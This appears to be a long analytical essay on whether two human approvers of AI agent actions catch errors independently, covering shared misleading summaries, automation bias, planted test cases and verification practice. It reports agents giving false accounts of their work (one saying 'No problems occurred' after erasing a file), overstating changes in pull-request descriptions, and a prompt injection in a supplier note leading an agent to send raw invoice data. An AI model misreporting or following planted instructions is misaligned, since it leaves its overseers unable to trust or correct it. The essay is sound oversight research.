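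Incentives can also affect how carefully engineers review code. In October 2026, Terkowitz published a memo to Amazon's engineers in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The memo said that long-term outcomes were the best measure of their work, but conceded that Amazon had in some cases used measures such as the number of code changes and reviews instead. It warned that these could do harm if they became targets. A senior engineer with a target number of reviews could meet it most easily by approving changes without checking them.

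## Does the AI system tie the two judgments together?

An engineer who reviews a change usually starts with its description. If an agent wrote the code, it probably wrote the description too, and every reviewer reads the same one. The agent can therefore be a shared cause of error, pushing both approvers towards the same mistake even if they never speak or see each other's verdicts.

At the retailer, the agent chose the evidence, wrote the summary and recommended deletion. The two approvers could have disagreed about whether ninety days without activity was long enough, but nothing on the screen gave either a reason to think about tax returns.

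### A limit that extra approvers can't lower

Suppose the agent's summary hides the fault in 10% of bad actions so completely that anyone relying on it will approve. Each approver misses 20% of the remaining bad actions, independently of the other. Out of 100 bad actions, one approver misses the 10 hidden ones and 18 others, or 28. Two approvers both miss the 10 hidden ones and 3.6 others, or 13.6. A third approver reduces this to 10.7, but no number of approvers using that summary can get below 10. In general, if the summary hides a share h of the faults and each of n approvers misses a share q of the rest, the joint miss rate is:

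h + (1 − h) × qⁿ

A company that knew only that each approver missed 28% of bad actions would expect two independent approvers to both miss 7.8%, but the true figure is nearly twice that. A better summary would help more than extra approvers. If the agent hid the fault in only 5% of bad actions, two approvers would both miss 8.8%, less than a hundred approvers would all miss with the original summary.

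More careful approvers face the same limit. If each missed only 5% of the visible faults, one person would miss 14.5% of all faults, and two would both miss 10.2%. The correlation between their errors would rise from 0.29 to 0.66, because most of the remaining mistakes would be shared. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) found a similar pattern among AI models that had to infer what their teammates wanted or believed. A weaker model had an error rate of 32%, and a stronger one 11%. The chance that three copies of the same model all misread the same teammate was 16% for the weaker model and 9% for the stronger one. If the copies had erred independently, those chances would have been 3.4% and 0.15%.

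*Odds Law* (2026) proves that majority votes have a limit of this kind whenever a shared cause can make most voters wrong. A four-eyes rule is less fragile because one sceptic can stop the action. If a vague summary led 60% of people to miss a fault, a large committee voting by majority would almost always approve, but five approvers who each had a veto would all miss it only 8% of the time. Under a four-eyes rule, the limit comes only from faults that nobody relying on the summary would notice.

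Real descriptions seem to be badly wrong less than 10% of the time, though the rate varies a lot between agents. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with code changes in 23,247 agent-written pull requests. They found a clear mismatch in 406 (1.7%), and the rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. In 45.4% of the 432 full or partial mismatches they classified by hand, the description claimed changes the agent had not made, and in 22.0% it understated the changes.

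The 1.7% is a share of all pull requests, whereas the 10% in the example is a share of bad actions, whose descriptions may be worse. The automated score that Gong and colleagues used also missed nearly half of the mismatches people had found in a test sample. More basically, the score compared descriptions only with the code. The retailer's summary would have passed, because the command did exactly what the summary said.

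Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the mismatched requests and 80.0% of the others, but this gap may overstate how often reviewers notice a mismatch. More than half of the mismatched requests came from Copilot, and maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those. Many may have been unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look out for empty changes and phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". For the other four agents, maintainers accepted 62% of mismatched requests and more than 80% of the rest.

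### What approval screens leave out

An agent can fail to mention a fault without trying to deceive, because it may not know what its command will do. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, including confirmed losses, demonstrated attacks and known weaknesses. Approval prompts showed the command the agent wanted to run, but not which files it would read, change or delete.

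A command to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the script. In another case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory. A second approver who knew the shorthand might have caught that mistake, but one who saw only the setup script's name could not have spotted a problem in its code.

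Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the reports. Automatic approval contributed to 80, often because users had grown tired of answering prompts. These counts don't measure how often prompts mislead people, because they come from failures that someone chose to report.

The retailer's approvers could have asked the agent for more detail, but the agent might not have been able to provide it. In 68% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

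People who use agents recognise the problem. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners generally understood what they could observe and review, such as outputs and changes, but were less sure how agents made decisions and used data. The paper also describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agents' task.

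### An experiment with four approval screens

Sometimes the screen shows the proposed action accurately, but an earlier step went wrong. Suppose a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is harmless, so an approver who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

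*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four screens for presenting such requests. Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen, each decided on six unsafe requests and six harmless ones, making 960 decisions in total. The last two screens contained the same facts. One listed the user's instructions and the agent's steps in time order, while the other also joined them into a statement of what the action would do, such as sending the auditor a file built from raw invoice rows.

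| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Description with exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log in time order | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts with a consequence summary | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The consequence summary probably helped too, but the evidence is weak. After statistical adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. For violations that depended on several linked steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 with either screen.

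Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than a real approver would see, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert. The experiment also tested people one at a time, so it doesn't show whether two people using the same screen would approve the same unsafe requests.

Every summary in the experiment was correct. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could cause the automation bias that summaries are meant to prevent, and they suggest testing this next. The program behind the summaries uses recorded events instead of the agent's own account, which removes one source of error. But in a separate test on 120 violations, it detected 107 (89.2%), reported 6 as unknown and missed 7.

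To estimate how those 7 misses might affect a pair, we can assume that approvers using the summary approve every violation the program misses, and that their other errors are independent. One approver would miss 28.6% of violations with the summary and 32.5% with the log. Both members of a pair would miss the same 11.3% of violations with the summary and 10.6% with the log. The summary would help a single approver but not a pair, because both members would trust it when it was wrong. This estimate is rough because people reading the same log would share some errors too, and an alert reader could check the summary against the events listed beside it.

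### When the AI also recommends an answer

An AI system can also tie two people's judgments together by giving both of them its conclusion. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease. They saw an AI system's answer and sources it had retrieved, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions.

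In 48 of those decisions, the physician's original answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians who saw no support for the AI's answer in its sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The AI's sources may not have caused the whole difference, because a physician who already found its answer persuasive might have been more likely to see support for it. Still, a second physician shown the same answer and misleading source could easily make the same mistake.

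Such reversals can be a small share of all decisions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports on experts who judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the errors larger. By the same measure, the rate among the physicians was about 2%.

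The AI in these studies gave different answers in different cases and was usually right. An agent asking for approval always recommends going ahead. Unless the agent also reports how confident it is, that recommendation can't help an approver tell its bad proposals from its good ones. The recommendation is also wrong for every bad action, so the results that matter for misses are those from cases where the AI was wrong.

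### Letting a second person settle disagreements

Automation bias is less of a problem if people judge a case before they see the AI's answer, or never see it at all. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies an arrangement in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who has seen neither answer decides.

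They compared this with giving people AI advice, using ten existing datasets with 41,809 human decisions. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. Separate judgments were more accurate in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points, but they required a second person's time in roughly a fifth to a half of cases.

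The advantage came from the 77% of cases where the AI was right. When the first person disagreed with a correct AI answer, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. People who gave a wrong answer and then received the same correct advice switched to it only 34% of the time.

When the AI was wrong, the result reversed. If the first person disagreed with the AI's wrong answer, the second person rejected it in only 47% of cases, while advised people kept their own correct answer in 80%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the second person, who was new to the case, because the advised people had already judged it correctly. But a company worried about bad actions has to consider who makes the final decision when the AI is wrong, and here the second person did worse than the advised people.

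The arrangement would also fail if the agent that proposed the action supplied the AI judgment. Since the agent always favours its own proposal, either person's approval would be enough for the action to go ahead, and the second person could approve it after the first had refused. On the retailer's figures, this would let through 36 of 100 bad actions instead of 4. The AI judge would have to be a separate system that could refuse.

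### The same mistake without any contact

The second people in *Beyond AI advice* could not have copied anyone, because the researchers paired people's judgments only after each person had judged alone. Yet when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, more than half of the second people gave the AI's wrong answer. If the second person had been equally likely to be right on every case, the 47% and the 71% would have been the same. The gap suggests that cases that were hard for the AI also tended to be hard for people, as Eckhardt and Lee's model of shared difficulty would predict.

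In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), the same group, Berger, Analytis and colleagues, looked at this more directly in six other datasets. They found that people agreed with each other, and with the machine, more than their accuracy alone would explain. In five of the six datasets, two people's decisions were more closely related than a person's and a machine's. People who decide separately often use the same information and process it in similar ways. A machine may use other information, so a separate AI judge could be a more independent second check than another person, although in the data on repeat arrests it was slightly less independent.

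Beaumaster and Schrater also looked at human judgments. In three datasets, three readers were all wrong 39, 2.7 and 2.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. A ratio as high as 39 is possible only where individual errors are fairly rare. Forecasters who could see their teammates' forecasts were wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters on different teams, but people who had only shared a training method showed no such increase. Seeing the same information therefore seems to matter more than learning the same technique, though 1.15 is a small effect compared with the others.

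AI systems and people may also share errors because the systems learned from human writing. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts from three older AI models with those on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77 with one another. Before ChatGPT came out, Metaculus forecasters already overestimated the chances of events in some of the same subject areas as the models. The correlation between the models' and the forecasters' errors across subject areas was 0.87, but it rests on only five areas and could be chance.

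Spiro then checked whether forecasters had picked up errors from AI after ChatGPT's release. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the release, community forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but they also moved towards the truth. After accounting for the movement towards the truth, Spiro found no detectable influence from AI. However, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and the forecasters were unusually skilled and much more accurate than the models. The result gives some reason to doubt that AI errors spread automatically, but little evidence about whether they would spread to a busy engineer reading an agent's summary.

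### AI help that reduced common errors

AI help can make people's mistakes less alike. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, ran two experiments at a Chinese hospital with 576 medical trainees who were new to diagnosing lung cancer from CT scans. In the first, they randomly assigned 336 trainees to get AI help while learning, while diagnosing, during both or not at all. Each trainee then judged 30 scans, half of which showed cancer. The AI highlighted the suspicious spot and estimated the chance of cancer, and it classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly.

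The researchers measured shared errors by taking each scan a trainee misjudged and counting how many of the 83 other trainees in the same group also misjudged it. They also calculated how often a majority of three trainees would be right, and how far this fell below the rate expected if their errors were independent.

| AI help | Correct diagnoses | Others making the same mistake | Majority of three correct | Loss from dependence |
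|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 57% | 70.5% | 5.1 points |
| Training only | 71.0% | 50% | 73.3% | 6.4 points |
| Diagnosis only | 75.5% | 31% | 82.6% | 2.3 points |
| Both | 81.3% | 26% | 88.8% | 2.0 points |

Common errors fell partly because people who made fewer mistakes had fewer to share. But the correlation between their errors also fell, from about 0.36 without AI to 0.09 with AI during diagnosis, by our estimate from the first two columns. The AI probably helped most with scans that nearly everyone would otherwise have misread. AI help during training improved individual accuracy but increased the loss from dependence, perhaps because all the trainees had learned from the same AI-labelled examples.

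Trainees who had the AI only during diagnosis rejected its answer 67% of the time when it was wrong and 23% of the time when it was right, so they weren't simply following it. They could see the whole scan and knew that the AI made mistakes, and the most accurate trainees won money.

However, trainees with AI help only during diagnosis missed more cancers than those with no help (29% against 21%), and missing a cancer is like approving a bad action. Their overall accuracy improved because they raised fewer false alarms. If the two correlations above also hold for missed cancers, both trainees in a pair would miss the same cancer about 10% of the time with or without the AI, because the greater independence of their errors would only offset the higher miss rate.

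The second experiment was more encouraging. Some trainees had AI help for the first 15 scans and then judged the other 15 alone. They were right on 87.7% of the scans they judged alone, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had help, and they missed fewer cancers. Their loss from dependence was 2.6 points instead of 5.2. He and colleagues suggest that the trainees learned by comparing the AI's reading of each scan with their own.

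### What could explain the different results

Shared AI advice can make people agree more because it gives them correct information. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), AI advice brought people's choices closer together. In tasks with a correct answer, the effect was stronger when the AI mentioned a number close to that answer. Two approvers who agree more often after reading an agent's explanation may both have understood the request better.

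Whether the AI ties the two judgments together depends a lot on whether people can still see the evidence behind its advice. The trainees had the full scan, so they could still see the tumour when the AI's estimate was wrong. The retailer's approvers would have had to leave the approval screen to find the tax records. It also matters whether people have the time and motivation to check, and which cases the AI gets wrong. An AI that is accurate on cases people tend to misjudge removes errors that both approvers would have made, but it confirms those errors if it gets the same cases wrong.

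These effects can occur together, and then each approver can miss fewer bad actions while the pair misses more. The approvers in the earlier pool miss 2% of the easy half of bad actions and 38% of the hard half. Suppose the agent's explanations reduce misses on the hard half to 10% but completely hide the fault in some share of all bad actions.

| Share of faults hidden | One approver misses | Two approvers both miss |
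|---|---|---|
| No AI explanation | 20% | 7.2% |
| 0% | 6% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 10.7% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 15.4% | 10.5% |

When the explanations hide 10% of faults, each approver makes fewer mistakes with the explanations than without them, but the pair misses more faults. On these figures, the explanations make the pair worse once the hidden share passes about 7%, but they make a single approver worse only once it passes about 15%. A company that tested the explanations on one approver at a time could therefore adopt them as an improvement and end up approving more bad actions.

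## How can independence be measured in a running scheme?

To learn how often two approvers miss the same bad action, a company needs both people's verdicts on actions it knows are bad. Ordinary approval records rarely identify enough bad actions, because the ones both people approved look the same in the log as good ones.

### Why agreement, approval rates and review times mislead

Suppose two excellent approvers each miss 1% of bad actions and wrongly block 0.5% of good ones, independently of each other. Suppose two careless approvers read nothing, and each refuses one request in 200 at random. Either pair would agree on 99.0% of the retailer's 10,000 actions, but the excellent pair would let through about one bad action a century, and the careless pair 99 a year.

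The excellent approvers would each approve 98.5% of requests and the careless ones 99.5%. A manager who didn't know how many requests were bad couldn't tell from these rates which pair was better. A rising approval rate is just as ambiguous, as the study of people reviewing agents' code showed.

Review times and confidence aren't much better measures. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface for checking an agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. In the *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) experiment, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose output sometimes had hidden defects. They were often highly confident while missing these defects. Many checked the output, but with generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and some found evidence of a defect and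 misread it.

### Planting bad actions safely

A more direct method is to test approvers with planted cases, which are known bad actions inserted into the approval queue. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for people who review AI agents' work at AI companies. Researchers have already tested automated monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues knew of no published test of the human reviewers behind them.

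At the retailer, a planted case could be a request to delete a decoy database full of invented tax records. The software that runs approved commands would have a list of planted requests and discard them whether or not they were approved. If that safeguard failed, the company would lose only the decoy. Someone outside the approvers' team would keep the list and warn the finance team about the decoy, in case an approver asked them who used the database.

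A forensic laboratory in Houston has taken similar precautions since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality team invents cases and submits them as ordinary police evidence. The team uses the names of real police officers, with their permission, and tells them about each case so that they don't give it away if an analyst calls. For fingerprint cases, the team uses staff members' prints, which it registers under false names in a local database and keeps out of state and federal ones.

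Both approvers must judge every planted case, including those the first refuses, and the company must record each verdict before the approvers discuss the case. In 40 cases at the Houston laboratory's firearms section, a second examiner compared bullets or cartridge cases without seeing the first examiner's conclusion. The two disagreed in 8 of them but settled every disagreement by discussion, so a record of final verdicts would have shown 40 agreements. By contrast, the FBI's fingerprint verifiers, who knew the first examiner's answer, seem to have hardly ever disputed it, although they were examining a different kind of evidence.

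### Counting the shared misses

Suppose the retailer plants 200 bad actions and gets these results:

| | Second approver missed | Second approver caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approver missed | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| First approver caught | 16 | 144 | 160 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Each approver missed 40 cases, or 20%. If their errors were independent, the second would have missed 20% of the 40 cases that the first missed, or 8. The second actually missed 24 of them, a miss rate of 60%, compared with only 10% for the cases the first had caught. Because the 60% is based on just 40 cases, it is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 45% to 74%. But even the low end is more than twice the second approver's overall miss rate of 20%.

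The joint miss rate is 24 out of 200, or 12%. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the error correlation:

r = (0.12 − 0.2²) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

Its 95% interval is roughly 0.35 to 0.65.

Researchers who compare image-recognition systems with people use a closely related measure called error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced to separate shared errors from the overlap expected by chance. It equals r when both judges are equally accurate. In that case, according to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025), it also equals the share of answers that one judge would be copying from the other if they judged independently the rest of the time. The retailer's second approver therefore performed as if he had copied his colleague on half of the cases. He may not have copied her at all, because cases that both found hard could produce the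 same table.

Klein and colleagues also warn that the measure can't be high when one judge is much more accurate than the other, and that it is zero if only one of them makes mistakes. A company should therefore report the four counts as well as r.

*Beyond accuracy* recommends showing each person the cases in a different random order, so that their errors don't coincide just because both get tired towards the end. That is good advice for an experiment, but a company testing its own approvers should probably keep their usual timing. If both review requests late on Friday, tiredness could make their errors coincide in real use too.

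### Separating difficulty from influence

The company can test whether the second approver is copying by hiding the first approver's verdict from him in a random half of the planted cases. Suppose the first approver misses 20 of the 100 cases in each half. The second approver also misses 8 of her 20 when her verdict is hidden and 16 of her 20 when he can see it.

His 40% miss rate with the verdict hidden is still twice his overall rate. Her verdict can't explain that, so the likely causes are hard cases, a misleading summary or a false belief they share. The rise from 40% to 80% is the effect of seeing that she approved. If he misses 20 cases in total in each half, r is 0.25 with her verdict hidden and 0.75 with it visible. The case counts are small, so the true effect of seeing her verdict could be anywhere from about 10 to 60 percentage points.

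The verdicts to hide have to be chosen at random, unlike in the English breast screening data, where the choice depended mostly on the centre. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* considers it infeasible to compare ways of getting a second opinion in real clinics, for reasons including cost, liability and privacy. Such a comparison should be much easier in an approval queue, where software controls what each person sees and every real action still needs both approvals.

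The company can also hide the first approver's verdict from the second on real requests. If the second approver refuses 3% of the requests the first has approved when her verdict is hidden, and 1% when he can see it, then seeing it changes what he does. But without knowing which requests were bad, the company can't tell whether the change is for the better.

Hiding verdicts doesn't reveal loafing, so the company could test for it by presenting some planted cases to him as needing only his approval. This is safe because a planted command never runs.

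### Estimating what both people missed

Planting cases takes work, and software engineers have tried to estimate missed faults from real inspections alone, using capture-recapture, a method borrowed from biologists who count animals. A biologist might catch 100 fish in a lake, mark and release them, and later catch another 100. If 20 of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population, so the lake holds roughly 500 fish.

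In software, each inspector's list of faults is like one catch. If the inspectors find n₁ and n₂ faults, and m faults are on both lists, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Each of the retailer's approvers caught 160 planted cases, and 144 of those were caught by both. The formula gives 160 × 160 / 144, or about 178 bad actions in total. Together the approvers caught 176, so the estimate implies that both missed only about 2, but they missed 24. If their errors had been independent, both would have caught 128 of the same cases, and the formula would have given the correct total of 200. Positive correlation increases the overlap between their lists, so the formula underestimates how many bad actions both missed.

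El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated this problem with documents that each contained 30 faults. With two good inspectors, the median estimate was 3% too low when all the faults were easy to find, 30% too low when a third were hard, and 57% too low when two-thirds were hard. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995) also found that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults, and proposed correcting the estimate with a factor based on past experience.

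It's less clear whether the method is useless for two people. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concluded that no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. El-Emam and Laitenberger instead tested whether the estimate led to the right decision about inspecting a document again. They recommended Chapman's variant, which did better than the usual practice of never reinspecting. An inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision, but a company that wants to know how many bad actions get past both approvers needs an accurate number, and the formula's estimate is far off.

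More sophisticated statistics don't remove the difficulty, because newer methods replace one assumption about dependence with another. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), which considers the method for finding gaps in AI agents' logs, notes that any count made this way depends on an assumption the data can't test.

Planted cases can be used to estimate the dependence between the approvers. In the table above, the product of the two counts where the approvers agreed, divided by the product of the two where they disagreed, is 144 × 24 / (16 × 16), or 13.5. This odds ratio would be 1 if the approvers were independent. Suppose that in a year of real requests, both approvers refuse the same 72 bad actions and each refuses another 8 that the other approves. Capture-recapture would estimate that both missed 8 × 8 / 72, or about 0.9. Multiplying by 13.5 gives 12, the true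 figure for the retailer at r = 0.5. This works only if both approvers judge every request, someone confirms that the refused actions really were bad, and the planted cases resemble the real ones.

### Do planted cases predict real performance?

Airports have the most experience with this question. They add fake weapons to X-ray images of bags and record whether screeners notice them, a technique called threat image projection. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these images shown to 728 screeners over four years. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

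Screeners who did better on planted images also did better on covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the planted ones. Planted cases therefore seem good for comparing people or tracking changes over time, but they make detection look better than it is. Buser and colleagues tested screeners individually, so we don't know whether two people's misses would be equally correlated on planted and real cases.

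Some planted images are easy to spot because they look unrealistic. Buser and colleagues cite Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger's *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), in which screeners considered about a third of the images unrealistic. Scores on planted images also rose over the four years, perhaps because the screeners improved or because they started to recognise images they had seen before.

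Experts can also behave differently when they know they are being tested. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months. No radiologist reported recognising one as a test. They missed 30% of the cancers, but when six of them later read the same images in a test session, they missed only 12%. Those six knew they were being tested, and they also had good reason to expect cancer because half of the images in the session showed it. A company that gave its approvers a folder of test cases once a year would probably also overestimate how well they catch errors in normal work.

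Planting too many cases in the normal queue can have the same effect. Evans and colleagues raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to 1%, which they thought too small a change to matter. If the retailer planted 200 cases in a year, the share of bad requests would rise from 1% to 2.9%. That might make its approvers more alert, which is welcome, but their results would be a weaker guide to how they perform without planted cases.

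The type of planted fault also affects the result. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven that every reviewer missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The summary in the retailer's case also had an omission, since it never mentioned who used the tax database. If a company planted only visibly wrong commands, it could easily conclude that its approvers' errors were nearly independent.

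Past incidents are a good source of realistic cases, though they include only faults that somebody eventually noticed. Evans and colleagues took some of their planted cancers from mammograms that radiologists had read as normal a year or two before another screening found the disease. A company could similarly take requests that both approvers let through and that later caused damage, and show them to different approvers with the agent's original summary.

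### When approvers recognise a test

By the end of 2018, analysts at the Houston laboratory had completed 901 planted cases and correctly identified 51 of them as tests. Some noticed that the handwriting on a form was too neat for a police officer, or that a fingerprint was too good. One examiner said a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never handled it. An approver might similarly recognize a test because its summary doesn't read like the agent's usual writing.

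The laboratory rewarded analysts with a gift card for spotting a test and charged them a dollar for a wrong guess. This helped the quality team make later cases more realistic, but Hundl and colleagues say it also made analysts hyperaware of the programme. A company should ask approvers to report suspected tests and analyse those cases separately. Some approvers may not report their suspicions, so the remaining results may still be somewhat too good.

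### How many planted cases are enough?

The precision of the conditional miss rate depends on how many of the planted cases the first approver misses. With 50 planted cases instead of 200, she would miss about 10. If the second approver missed 6 of those, the 95% interval for his 60% conditional miss rate would run from about 31% to 83%. A more accurate first approver means the company has to plant more cases. To get 40 first misses, it would have to plant 800 if she misses 5% and 4,000 if she misses 1%.

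The Houston laboratory aimed to plant cases equal to 5% of its monthly work. At that rate, the retailer would plant about 500 cases a year. One year of cases would be more than enough if approvers miss 20% of them, but it would take eight years to plant enough if they miss only 1%. Harder cases would produce more misses, but r depends on the mix of cases, so the result might not apply to easier ones. Klein and colleagues found that even with 400 trials, the interval for error consistency is about 0.2 wide, and it is wider when people are nearly always right.

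A company that rotates its approvers has to spread its planted cases over many pairs. Ten engineers can form 45 pairs, so 200 planted cases would give each pair only four or five. The 200 cases are enough to estimate the average correlation across the scheme, but four or five are far too few to estimate it for any one pair. Buser and colleagues found that airports needed about 100 planted images per person to rank individual screeners even roughly, and more as scores approached the maximum.

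### Measuring false blocks as well

If the company counts only misses, an approver can get a perfect score by refusing everything. Evans and colleagues avoided this by planting normal mammograms too. Radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of these in their normal work and 27% in the test session, though the difference could be due to chance. At least some of their apparent improvement at finding cancer may therefore have come from being more willing to call any image suspicious.

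The company also has to decide in advance how to score an approver who asks for more detail. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports no wrong conclusions in 51 planted cases at the Houston laboratory, but examiners answered "inconclusive" in 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite answer. The laboratory accepted these answers because some of the evidence was deliberately poor. A request for more detail only postpones the decision, so the company should wait for the final verdict and score that.

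False blocks need their own two-by-two table, because their correlation may differ from the correlation between misses. The company doesn't have to plant many harmless requests to fill in this table, since most real requests are harmless and the retailer's first approver wrongly blocks 495 of them a year. If the second approver also judges the requests that the first one refused, the company can investigate a random sample of everything either approver refused and count how often both blocked the same harmless action.

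## Which arrangements make a second approval worth having?

If the retailer's planted cases show that its two approvers miss many of the same bad actions, what the company should change depends on why they miss them. Hiding the first approver's verdict stops the second from copying it, but both will still believe a misleading summary. Feedback may make them work harder, but they won't find the tax records by studying the summary for longer.

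The table compares nine changes. "Tested" means researchers have compared the change with an alternative, though rarely with people approving an AI agent's actions. "Plausible" means the case for the change rests on incidents, reasoning or experiments about something else.

| Change | What it removes | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the first verdict | Copying and deference | Tested, mostly by comparing screening centres | More disagreements to settle |
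| Have the second person work out the expected result first | Anchoring on the proposal | Tested: large gains for copying data, little for interpreting it | Time |
| Give the second person a separate data source | A shared misleading summary | Plausible, with strong support from bank failures | Time, and keeping the source accurate |
| Pair people with different weaknesses | Shared blind spots | Tested in small experiments | One of them may be too weak overall |
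| Give them different managers and incentives | Pressure from rank, loyalty and shared profit | Plausible | An outsider may know less about the work |
| Record both verdicts before any discussion | Pressure to agree | Plausible | A short delay |
| Tell each person what they missed | Loafing | Tested, mainly on students | Planting enough cases |
| Rotate the pairs | Mutual leniency | Plausible | New pairs may work less well together |
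| Require two approvals only for serious actions | Fatigue and habit | Plausible, though one survey points the other way | Someone may class a dangerous action as minor |

Hiding the first verdict and recording verdicts are worth doing even on moderate evidence, because software can do both with little effort. To hide the first verdict, the retailer would have to send the second approver the 575 requests a year that the first refuses, which would add about 6% to his work. Giving him different information takes more effort, but neither hiding nor recording verdicts would have saved the tax database.

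### Three kinds of check in a nuclear plant

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009) distinguishes several kinds of check by where the second person is and when they check. Watson and Sides quote its definitions in "Check Mate", their framework for designing human checks.

In peer checking, a colleague stands with the person acting and, before a valve is closed, for example, agrees that it is the right valve and the right thing to do. Concurrent verification is more formal. The two people are also together, but each separately confirms the valve's condition before, during and after the action. In independent verification, the second person comes later and confirms the valve's position without having watched anyone set it.

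The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993) explains why the second person should check separately from the first. Someone who watches an operator check a label and turn a valve will naturally assume that the operator got it right, even if the operator misread the label. A verifier who goes through the procedure alone has to read the label too. The retailer's second approver looks at the same screen as his colleague and knows that his colleague has agreed, so his approval is close to a peer check, however it is logged.

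Independent verification usually follows the action, so it helps only if there is still time to correct a mistake. If a mistake could immediately shut down critical equipment, the guide recommends concurrent verification, even though the verifier then sees what the operator does. A company with an AI agent can avoid this compromise by holding the agent's command in a queue, so the second approver can check it separately and still stop it.

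The guide applies the same principle to calculations. Before starting a reactor, staff estimate the control rod position at which the chain reaction will sustain itself. In at least two incidents, nobody noticed an error in this estimate until the startup was under way, and the department then required two independent calculations. If a computer program does the arithmetic, two people must separately determine its inputs, because running the program twice on one person's numbers would repeat any mistake in them. Two approvers who each ask the agent for a fresh summary have the same problem if the agent writes both summaries from the same incomplete records.

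These practices are based more on experience and reasoning than on measurement. Watson and Sides found no evidence on how well the different kinds of check work in nuclear plants. The 1993 guide, which the U.S. Department of Energy has since archived, treats two operators as unlikely to make the same mistake independently, but it does not account for mistakes that are easy for anyone to make.

### Working out the answer or reviewing it

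The best evidence that people should produce an answer from scratch comes from a study of typing data from paper forms. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 students to three methods of entering 30 data sheets. One group typed every sheet twice, and the computer showed where the two versions differed. Another typed each sheet once and compared the screen with the paper by eye. The third typed each sheet once, without a separate check.

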